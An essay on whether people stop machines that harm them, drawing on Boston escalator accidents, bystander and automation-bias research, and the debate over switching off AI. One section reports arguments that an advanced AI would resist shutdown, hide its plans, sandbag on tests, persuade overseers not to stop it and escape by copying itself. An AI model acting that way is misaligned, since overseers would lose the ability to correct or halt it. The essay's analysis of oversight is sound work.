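# Would people disable a machine that is harming them? Self-preservation, deference to automation and the design of shutdown

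## What has to happen for a person to stop a machine?

Most powered machines have a control that lets people stop them, such as a plug, a brake, a red button or, for software, an account that an administrator can close. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that in 1893 the United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Lawmakers now debate comparable controls for artificial intelligence. Whether a control protects anyone depends partly on how well it works and partly on whether people nearby see the harm, trace it to the machine and act in time. People nearby behaved very differently in two accidents on the same escalator near Boston in 2026, although the control was the same.

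Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, lost his footing near the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, and the machinery caught his coat. Surveillance video described in Braddish's *Escalator accident* shows him trying to unzip the coat and pull free, then collapsing as the fabric tightens around his neck, while more than a dozen commuters walk past. One man stopped to check on him and then left, and a group pulled at his legs, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026). None of the riders pressed the marked stop button they had passed. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. Perez writes that a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, about 23 minutes after the fall. McCluskey died on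 9 March.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person just ahead pressed the emergency stop, and that the rider had a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

Two cases cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. News outlets had spread the February video in May, and a rider who had seen it would not have needed a poster. The circumstances also differed. The person who pressed the button in July was on the escalator, right in front of the one who fell, whereas the February riders went by on a parallel staircase, past a man who soon stopped moving. And people in Boston had pressed these buttons long before the campaign reminded them to. When an escalator at Back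 Bay station ran backwards in September 2021 and hurt nine people, a passenger pressed the red button, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. NBC10 Boston describes someone doing the same at that station in 2011. In June 2026, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had trapped a person by loose clothing, and the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records no injury. Measuring the campaign's effect would require comparing the share of such accidents in which a rider pressed the button before and after the campaign began.

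### Six steps, and how losses multiply

For a person to stop a harmful machine, six things have to go right:

1. The person notices the harm.
2. They attribute it to the machine.
3. They decide to act.
4. They believe that they may stop the machine.
5. They reach the control while it can still help.
6. The control works.

In February the sixth step worked, since the escalator stopped once the employee intervened. The riders did not get past one of the earlier steps, and a silent video cannot show which. A man lying still in a station before dawn can look asleep or drunk. Braddish reports that first responders gave McCluskey Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses, along with CPR. That may have been routine, but it suggests how unclear the cause of his condition could be to someone walking by. The riders who pulled at his legs completed more of the steps, since they noticed him and decided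 to help, but they left the escalator running. Perhaps they did not see it as the cause, did not know about the button, or thought the button was for staff. The MBTA's statement afterwards said that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency" and gave the location of the buttons, which addresses the fourth and fifth steps.

A step that succeeds nine times in ten sounds reliable. But the chain succeeds only if every step does, so if the steps are independent their chances multiply:

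0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

If stopping a machine takes six steps and a person has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, they will stop it only about half the time. Perfecting one step, say by making the button impossible to overlook, would raise that only to 59%. To stop the machine 90% of the time, the person would have to succeed at each step about 98.3% of the time.

In practice, the steps are not independent. Someone who knows where the button is probably also knows that the public may press it, so successes tend to cluster in the same people, which would make the true figure higher than 53%. (It could reach 90% at most, if the same people passed every step or failed every one.) Failures can cluster too, and this matters more across a crowd. Pressing the button takes only the first five steps. If twelve riders had each had a 59% chance of pressing it, independently of one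 another, the chance that nobody pressed it would have been about one in 45,000. Either each rider's chance was far lower, or something common to all of them kept them from pressing it. Experiments on bystanders are relevant to which explanation is right. The February case does look unusual beside the cross-national CCTV research that Perez cites, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts.

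Perez also describes six scenarios of his own in which a stop fails, and several fail at an identifiable step in the chain. In one, an AI system sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, so the owner notices too late. In another, an assistant drifts beyond its task through a series of moves, none of them alarming by itself, so there is no single moment for anyone to notice. In a third, a pilot continues an unstable approach to the runway although the rules require another attempt, and the missing step is the decision to abandon the approach. In one scenario that does not fit the chain, an AI system diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants, and the plants stay down for days even though somebody successfully halts the system.

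### What counts as a stop

A person *overrides* a machine by replacing its action with a human decision while the machine keeps running, as a driver does by braking against the cruise control. A person *disables* a machine by ending its ability to act, for instance by cutting its power or withdrawing its access. For software, withdrawing access can mean revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection.

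An *emergency stop* is a control that a single human action triggers and that overrides the machine's other functions. This definition follows ISO 13850, the international standard for such controls on machinery. *Kill switch* is the everyday and legislative term for a means of halting a system quickly, often remotely; a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez objects to the term because it makes stopping a machine sound like a matter of installing the right device. He argues that someone must also have the authority to use the device, and that someone must have good enough evidence to justify using it.

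The desalination scenario depends on the *safe state*, the condition a system must reach for its stop to count as successful. An escalator is in a safe state when it stands still. At a chemical plant, cutting the power may be dangerous, because the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez complains that the Act does not specify what a safe state would be.

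The question is hardest to answer for an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's file system, to pursue a task over many steps with limited supervision. Halting an agent does not recall instructions it has already sent or cancel jobs it has already scheduled, so stopping it cleanly also requires dealing with those.

People can make two kinds of error. In a *missed stop*, nobody stops a machine that needs stopping, as with the riders in February. In a *needless stop*, someone stops a machine that is doing no harm. Needless stops can also injure people, since an escalator that halts abruptly can throw riders down. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unadvertised because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's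 clothing and strangled the rider. London leaves the button open to everyone, but its byelaws make it an offence to stop an escalator except in an emergency. A conspicuous button makes both rescue and mischief more likely, so anyone who designs a stop is choosing a balance between the two errors, even if unintentionally.

### Who holds the control

The chain also runs differently depending on who can work the control.

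Sometimes the victim is the one with the stop control. Victims usually know they are being hurt before anyone else does, and they hardly need persuading to act. However, the accident itself can put the control out of reach. McCluskey lay at the foot of the escalator, where one of the two stop buttons is, but he was struggling with his coat.

A bystander can still move freely, but has to work out what is happening to someone else and whether it is their place to interfere. In both Davis accidents, stopping the machine depended on bystanders, who could have used the button without permission. Some machines don't allow this. In another of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The child may notice the fire, understand it and want to stop it, but have no button to press.

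When an organisation controls the shutdown, the six steps can be divided among several people. One employee sees the problem, another traces its cause, a manager has the authority to act, and perhaps an engineer in a different building has the password. The shutdown can fail at each handover. Chemical plants faced this problem long before AI companies did. American federal rules assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the worker who first sees the danger has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

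According to Perez, the ability to stop a machine is divided further with AI agents. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the owner of the computers can each stop only part of the system, and whoever profits from its running may have little reason to try. His analysis of recorded AI incidents, coded by two language models, found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

### "We can always just switch it off"

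Many people think none of this matters much for AI, because a dangerous system could simply be turned off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reported that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response he heard from AI researchers to warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, gives the popular form: "Can't we just switch it off?" Both writers reject the claim, so these wordings come from its opponents. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, made a version of it himself in December 2024, when he warned that AI systems might soon be so dangerous that people would "seriously need to think about unplugging" them. Decades earlier, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science,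 had raised the idea of "turning off the power at strategic moments", though Russell says Turing put little faith in it.

Others defend the premises the claim needs. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said there was "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people built them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with the serious risks. Neither man mentions an off switch in the remarks Russell quotes. But if both are right, someone would probably use the switch when it was needed, and the machine would not try to stop them.

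The people who doubt the claim are making several separate arguments, which answer to different parts of the chain.

The people who control a machine must be willing to stop it and believe they are entitled to. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the most powerful AI systems run in corporate data centres and that companies are slow to shut down systems that earn them money. It argues that when companies observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. This is a claim about what companies do unprompted. Anthropic did withdraw two models from all its users in June 2026, but under a government directive that it contested. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that an AI system might talk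 its overseers out of stopping it. Pinker's safety culture is an answer to such worries, and Russell replies that such a culture, where it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail.

A second group of arguments concerns *knowledge*, since people won't stop a machine if they haven't noticed the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a smarter-than-human system to hide its plans until it can escape, so that its operators learn of the problem too late. Hastings-Woodhouse points to "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. Schmidt's remark assumes that people would recognise when to unplug the machine, which the doubters deny.

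The rest of the dispute is about *means*, that is, whether anyone could reach a control and whether it would work. Russell argues that a superintelligent system would foresee the switch and take steps against it. He compares switching such a system off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, just by putting stones on the right squares. The system would not need a wish to live, he says, because it cannot achieve whatever objective people gave it if it is off. He makes the same argument in reply to LeCun, since self-preservation need not be built in if it follows from almost any goal. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that by the time operators noticed an escape, copies might already be running on stolen computers or in the data centre of a state unwilling to help.

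According to Perez, a model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email or moving money, and people can halt that software by ordinary methods whatever the model produces. But Perez adds that an agent's work may run through several such programs with different owners, and halting one can leave the others running.

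## What do accounts of self-preservation predict?

The belief that people would stop a machine that was hurting them rests on the assumption that people protect their own lives. Philosophers, psychologists and disaster researchers have each developed versions of this assumption, and they disagree about what a person in danger does first. Most of them had attackers, predators or fires in mind, so applying their work to machines requires some extrapolation.

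### The right to resist

Thomas Hobbes gave the assumption its best-known philosophical form in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a government may each do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, and that they escape the resulting war of everyone against everyone by giving up most of this freedom to a sovereign. They keep the right to resist a violent attack on their lives. In chapter 14, Hobbes reasons that people give up rights voluntarily and expect some good in return, and that nobody could gain anything by giving up this one. A promise not to defend oneself is therefore void, and anyone who seems to make one has not understood his own words. Hobbes extends this to wounds and imprisonment, partly because a man who sees others coming at him violently cannot tell whether they mean to kill him.

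In chapter 21, Hobbes applies the argument to people living under a government. He holds that even a justly condemned man may disobey an order to kill or wound himself, to submit to his attackers, or to go without food, air or medicine. He had noted earlier that armed guards accompany criminals to their execution. The guards are there because the prisoner will want to resist, and they usually stop him.

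Hobbes's argument concerns what people will want to do and what nobody can oblige them to accept. It doesn't predict whether they will succeed. Of the six steps to stopping a machine, his argument explains the decision to act and, for the victim, the belief that acting is allowed. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a press has both, but may still lose an arm if the stop button is behind him.

Hobbes gives less support for resisting harm to others. He says a man may refuse to accuse his father, wife or benefactor because their condemnation would make him miserable, but he gives no similar reason for protecting a stranger.

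### From distant danger to contact

In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defensive behaviour depends on how close it perceives a predator to be. They called the scale the predatory imminence continuum, and it has three stages:

- *Pre-encounter.* The animal has left a safe place for one where predators may be about, but it has not detected any. It explores cautiously, and according to *Anxiety, fear, panic*, a study of stress in mice, it also eats bigger meals and spends less time foraging.
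- *Post-encounter.* The animal has detected a predator. It freezes, its heart slows and it fixes its attention on the threat, as *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* (2026) describes.
- *Circa-strike.* The predator is making contact or is about to. The animal bursts into vigorous movement to flee or fight.

*Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* matches these stages to anxiety, fear and panic. "Panic" here means an individual animal's frantic reaction to contact, not mass panic.

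The account predicts that people will be wary when they walk into a workshop, freeze and stare when a machine does something alarming, and struggle violently once it has hold of them. It does not predict that they will press a stop button. *Adaptation of Threat Responses* explains that under threat an animal's behaviour narrows to a small set of defensive reactions that protected its ancestors. Pulling away from whatever is gripping you is one of these reactions, whereas pressing a button has to be learned. Steven McCluskey's attempts to unzip his coat and pull free at Davis station fit this prediction, though he may have been unable to reach the control.

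According to *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, the imminence of a threat depends on psychological distance as well as on physical distance, time and probability. This could matter a good deal for how people respond to machines. A commuter who rides an escalator every morning stands a few centimetres from moving steel, but she probably does not feel she is in danger at all.

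Much of the evidence comes from rodents, and applying it to people raises a problem about what "fear" means. Dean Mobbs and colleagues, who apply the idea of graded threat to humans in *The ecology of human fear* (2015), report an objection by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. He thinks researchers use the same word for conscious feelings, behaviour and bodily responses, which may not occur together. If he is right, we could not infer how someone reacted to a machine from the fact that they felt afraid of it.

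### Freezing

The survival psychologist John Leach argued in 2004 that some disaster victims die because they freeze while they could still escape. In his account, the brain needs time to form a response to an unfamiliar event, and a fast-moving disaster doesn't leave enough. People who have practised a response can retrieve it much faster. If he is right, a person who had rehearsed pressing the stop button would respond faster than one who had only seen it.

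Leach's evidence has weaknesses. He relied on official inquiries and reports from survivors and witnesses, and the people most affected by freezing may have died. Witnesses also can't easily tell whether someone is unable to move or is watching, waiting for instructions or unconvinced of the danger. And collecting cases of freezing doesn't establish how common it is.

Laboratory experiments measure a milder kind of freezing. According to *Incident experience predicts freezing-like responses in firefighters*, researchers typically show people unpleasant images and record whether their bodies sway less and their hearts slow down. This kind of freezing seems to help people act. *Freeze for action* (2017) describes an experiment by Gladwin and colleagues in which participants, under threat of an electric shock, faced a figure who would draw either a phone or a gun. Armed participants could prevent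 the shock by shooting in time, while unarmed participants could do nothing. The armed participants froze more, the opposite of what we would expect if freezing were a sign of helplessness.

In *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence*, Rösler and Gamer (2019) exposed 50 young adults to unpleasant stimuli that the participants could sometimes escape. When escape was possible, participants' hearts slowed and they looked around less, and these changes predicted a faster escape.

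In both experiments, however, the participants knew which action would save them. Someone beside an unfamiliar machine may have to search for that action, and looking around less would make the search harder. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* also notes that freezing can interfere with active avoidance in animals, and that some animals never learn to avoid a threat and keep freezing instead. The laboratory work therefore casts doubt on the idea that a motionless person is helpless, but it does not refute Leach, whose cases involved people with no ready response.

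### Delay instead of panic

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), a review of research on how people respond to hazards, concludes that panic is rare. When people do respond badly, the cause is more often poor information than faulty thinking.

Lindell and Perry's model begins with sights, sounds and smells, the behaviour of others, and warnings. People have to receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it. They form beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions and the other parties involved, such as the authorities. They then decide what to do, and circumstances help or hinder them in doing it. Lindell and Perry do not claim that everyone goes through every stage in order. For example, a highly trusted official can sometimes get people to leave at once without explaining why.

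At any stage, people who are uncertain look for more information. Lindell and Perry warn that they can keep looking until it is too late to act. Hazards differ in how much uncertainty they leave. The funnel and roar of a tornado are unmistakable, but the sea drawing back before a tsunami is easy to misread, and people cannot sense ionising radiation. Machine hazards vary in the same way. It is obvious when a saw throws its blade, but users may notice nothing while software slowly corrupts a set of records.

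Lindell and Perry draw on a psychological theory that people's attitude to a protective action predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the hazard. Someone may therefore be very afraid of an escalator but leave it running because they are unsure what the stop button does. Lindell and Perry also describe early research that blamed low earthquake preparedness on people's belief that dealing with earthquakes was the federal government's responsibility. A rider who thinks the stop button is for staff is making a similar assumption.

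The 2001 attack on the World Trade Center provides unusually good measurements of delay. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 randomly selected survivors by telephone and more than 225 in person. In the north tower, which the first aircraft hit, the median time from the impact until people left their floor was three minutes on floors up to the 76th and five minutes on floors 77 to 91, nearest the impact, according to Averill, Mileti and colleagues in *Federal Investigation of the Evacuation of the World Trade Center*. Fire Engineering's *People in Fires* notes that some people left immediately and others waited more than 15 minutes.

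NIST could interview only survivors, which might have hidden the longest delays. This probably matters little for the lower floors of the north tower, because NIST's estimates imply that 107 of the roughly 7,500 people below the 92nd floor died, or less than 2%. The problem is more serious in the south tower. NIST reports that over 90% of the survivors there had started to leave before the second aircraft hit it, but people who had not started were more likely to die, so the figure for everyone in the building must have been lower. A better measure is the share of people above the 78th floor, the lowest that the aircraft struck, who got below the impact zone in time. About three-quarters did, but the rest did not, although the north tower was burning and they had 16 minutes between the two impacts. Part of the reason may be an announcement at about nine o'clock that told people to return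 to their offices.

In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) found that people who considered the event more serious took longer to start evacuating, as did those who saw more signs of damage and those who looked for more information. One might expect people who saw more danger to leave sooner, but the finding fits Lindell and Perry's model if alarm led people to find out what was happening before they moved. The evidence is correlational, however, and smoke and debris could also have slowed people by blocking their way. NIST found longer delays among people higher up, whereas Kuligowski and Mileti found that being on a lower floor predicted longer delays.

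A three-minute delay did not matter to most people in the north tower, which stood for 102 minutes, but it would matter to someone caught in a machine. Leaving an office, though, means collecting belongings and finding colleagues, while stopping an escalator takes one press. The evacuation figures show that ordinary people hesitate even when their own lives are at stake, but those figures are a poor guide to how long someone would hesitate before pressing a stop button.

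### Bystanders

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how the presence of others affects what people do. According to the psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room, either alone or with two others. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. The smoke thickened until it filled the room.

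According to CNM, 75% of the people who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. Only one of the eight three-person groups (12%) did, and only three of the eight ever reported it. In another version, participants sat with actors told to shrug at the smoke and keep writing, and one participant in ten reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes Latané and Darley's description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

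If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

So nearly every group should have reported the smoke within four minutes. Only one in eight did, which is the rate we would expect if each person's chance of reporting it had dropped to about 4%. That estimate is rough because there were only eight groups, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The participants were breathing the smoke themselves, so if it had come from a fire, they would have been failing to save themselves, although the experiment is usually described as an example of people failing to help others.

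The usual explanation is that each person looked to the others to judge whether anything was wrong, and the others appeared calm. This could explain how a dozen commuters might pass the same escalator without anyone pressing the button, since each person who walks by makes the situation look more ordinary to the next. A separate explanation, diffusion of responsibility, applies when people recognise an emergency but feel less obliged to act because others could.

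In real fights, however, bystanders usually intervene. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average 3.76 did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1.

This contradicts Latané and Darley less directly than it may seem. An average of 16.29 bystanders were present, so roughly three-quarters of them did nothing. A victim can be likely to get help from a crowd even if each member is less willing to help than they would have been alone, and Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether bystanders were less willing. Most of their footage came from entertainment districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. They also counted mild actions, such as a calming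 gesture, though the lack of sound, which kept them from counting anything people said, may offset this. For other methods, they cite rates of 10.8% and 73.8% from official case files, and between 26.2% and 39.5% from observers in bars.

A fight is also easier to recognise than smoke from a vent. The danger is plain, there is an aggressor, and pulling the two people apart would obviously help. Philpot and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which bystanders were less passive when they saw a situation as dangerous. When a person is lying at the bottom of an escalator, there is no visible attacker, and the useful action is to stop the escalator rather than attend to the person.

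The nine-in-ten figure also has limited use for predicting whether people would stop a machine, because Philpot and colleagues counted practical help to an injured victim as an intervention. By that standard, the riders who pulled at McCluskey's legs intervened, even though the escalator kept running. Bystanders may be likely to help someone whom a machine is hurting but unlikely to stop the machine.

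### Slow harm and shared harm

The dangers discussed so far arrive within minutes, but the harm from smoking can take decades. Many smokers know the risk, want to stop and need nobody's permission, yet they repeatedly try and fail. One more cigarette makes almost no difference to their health, while going without it is unpleasant straight away. In Fanselow's terms, the threat stays distant until the disease appears, so it doesn't trigger the struggle that contact would. Nicotine is addictive, which limits the comparison with machines, but smoking shows that people can know about a harm, decide to end it, have the means to do so and still carry on.

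Other products keep their users because everyone else uses them. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later offer some of them a randomly chosen sum, and only students who had asked for that sum or less could get the offer.

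TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit while everyone else stayed on, and Instagram users wanted $47. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers said that they were asking other participants at the university to quit too. When they then asked about deactivating the platform for every participant on campus at once, the average TikTok user was willing to *pay* $24, and the average Instagram user $6. People who did not use the platforms would pay even more.

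Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By comparison, only 5% of respondents wanted a world without a maps app, which has no social component. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the academic version of the work, estimates that the two platforms benefit students by the standard economic measure but make them worse off once it includes the costs to non-users.

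The estimated size of the trap depends on how users are asked. Judged by their willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if the platform disappeared from campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the corresponding figures were 46% and 57%. The participants were all students, and four weeks without an app on one campus is very different from abolishing it. The payments also measure people's preferences, not whether the apps harm them.

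Even so, the experiment covers a situation that the other accounts of self-preservation leave out. Any of these students could have deleted their own account at any time, but the platform would have kept running and they would have been left out. Many wanted to stop the platform for everyone, but no individual student had a control that could do that.

### Predictions for four kinds of harm

The table applies each account to harm from a machine, which in most cases its proponents did not study. "No prediction" means the account does not cover that kind of harm.

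| Account | Sudden and visible | Slow | Ambiguous | Done to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's right to resist | The victim tries to resist, even against the odds | Little resistance until the danger is present | The victim resists anything that looks like a violent attack | People may protect those whose loss would make them miserable; no prediction for strangers |
| Threat imminence | Freezing, then a struggle at contact, but not necessarily a press of the button | Wariness at most | Caution and closer attention | No prediction |
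| Leach's account of freezing | People without a practised response may not act in time | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Protective Action Decision Model | Fast action if people recognise the danger and know what to do | Little action if people think someone else is responsible | A search for information, perhaps until it is too late | No direct prediction, though other people's behaviour serves as a cue |
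| Bystander research | Someone usually intervenes in an obvious conflict | No prediction | People who are alone usually act; groups often do not | Someone is likely to help the victim, but may not stop the machine |
| Product market trap | No prediction | People keep using the product while wishing it gone for everyone | No prediction | Users stay on, which adds to the cost for non-users |

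## Why do people defer to machines and hesitate to switch them off?

People who work with machines often depend on them for warnings. A pilot learns of an engine fire from a display, and a night nurse learns from a monitor that a patient's heart has stopped. If the display is wrong or stays blank, the person may never notice the harm, and noticing it is the first of the six steps to stopping a machine. Some people see evidence that contradicts the display and still follow it.

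*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation complacency* is their term for monitoring a machine less closely when it has usually worked.

### Missing prompts and wrong prompts

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran some of the best-known experiments on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt, from *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it.

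Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

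Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

The students with the aid followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so their estimates don't support the idea that they trusted it too much. They also did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without it. Taking the aid away would have prevented the errors it caused but led to a larger number of ordinary ones.

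These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which the display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so. So deference can lead people to shut a machine down needlessly or to leave it running when they should stop it, depending on what the machine recommends.

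Aviation Today lists several possible reasons people defer to machines. People like to save effort, they try less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as an authority. They can also feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, much as bystanders may fail to act because they share responsibility with other people.

### How attention drifts

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed this research and proposed that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate attention. An operator with several tasks and a reliable machine spends less time watching the machine, because the other tasks need more of her attention. With each hour that nothing goes wrong, checking seems less necessary, so she does it even less. When the machine does fail, she lacks the information she needs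 to catch the failure. If she does notice a failure, she becomes more careful for a while.

How much people defer to a machine depends on the operator, the workload and the machine. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two manual flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Participants who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

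Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. People could look directly at an instrument that contradicted the automation and still fail to take in what it showed. Adding a second person or a second gauge may therefore not solve the problem.

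Researchers disagree about how to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate missing advice with complacency and wrong advice with automation bias, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey count both kinds of error as automation bias. The distinction matters for stopping machines because the remedies differ. An independent alarm could help someone who has stopped watching, but it would do less for someone who trusts the machine over the alarm.

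### When deference is reasonable

Following a machine against one's own judgement is often the right choice. Suppose a machine reports either "safe" or "dangerous" and is wrong in one case out of 1,000. A person judging alone is right 90% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. They can disagree in two ways:

Machine wrong, person right: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

Machine right, person wrong: 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999

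The chance that the machine is the one in error, given that they disagree, is therefore

0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. Someone who thinks that a machine is doing harm while it reports that all is well would be mistaken more than 99 times out of 100.

Whether to stop the machine also depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the harm that a justified stop would avert and *C* the loss that a needless one would cause. Stopping is better on average when 0.009 × *H* is greater than 0.991 × *C*, or when *H* is more than about 110 times *C*.

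If halting a production line costs $50,000 and the feared fault would spoil $100,000 of goods, the worker should let the line run. But suppose a needless escalator stop costs $200 in lost time and a technician's visit. Then it is worth stopping for any harm above about $22,000, and a crushed hand is far worse than that. A person can accept that the machine is probably right and still have good reason to press the button. (This leaves out the chance that the stop itself hurts someone, which would raise *C*.)

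The result also depends on the error rates. A machine that errs once in 1,000 cases on average may err far more often in conditions its designers did not expect. If it errs once in 20 cases there, the chance that it is wrong when it and the person disagree rises to 32%, and stopping it is the better choice once the harm it could do is a little over twice the loss from a needless stop. A person who can see flames is also much better than 90% reliable. If she is right 999 times in 1,000, she and the original machine are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree.

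None of this excuses the students in Skitka's experiment for following the aid when the gauges contradicted it, because they knew the gauges were never wrong. The aided students also kept the target centred no better than the others did, so relying on the aid doesn't seem to have left them more attention for the joystick, which might have justified not looking at the gauges at all.

The calculation also assumes that whoever decides bears all the consequences. An employee whose manager will blame him for stopping the machine needlessly, but not for trusting it, has reason to wait for far more than 110 to 1.

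### The robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested deference in something closer to an emergency. A wheeled robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers one at a time to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. While the volunteer was behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the smoke and the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. There were marked exit signs along the way the volunteer had come in.

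In the main experiment, the robot first guided 13 people efficiently to the conference room and took another 13 on a roundabout route. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The researchers then tried more obvious failures on 16 others. According to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. The robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. The table combines Robinette's totals from R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) with the dark-room results from Gizmodo Australia.

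| Robot's behaviour | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakdown variants | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room during the alarm | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The unanimous result in the main experiment is less damning than it looks. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, and the robot pointed somewhere else. Gizmodo Australia remarks that participants might have assumed the robot's programmers had sent it to the best exit. A detour on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence of whether a robot has the right map of the fire exits. However, slides by Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, cite evidence that evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered by,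 so the robot probably did change where people went.

The dark room is a better test because following the robot there made little sense. Four of the six people did not leave by the marked exit, but with a sample this small, the true proportion could plausibly be anything from about 22% to 96%.

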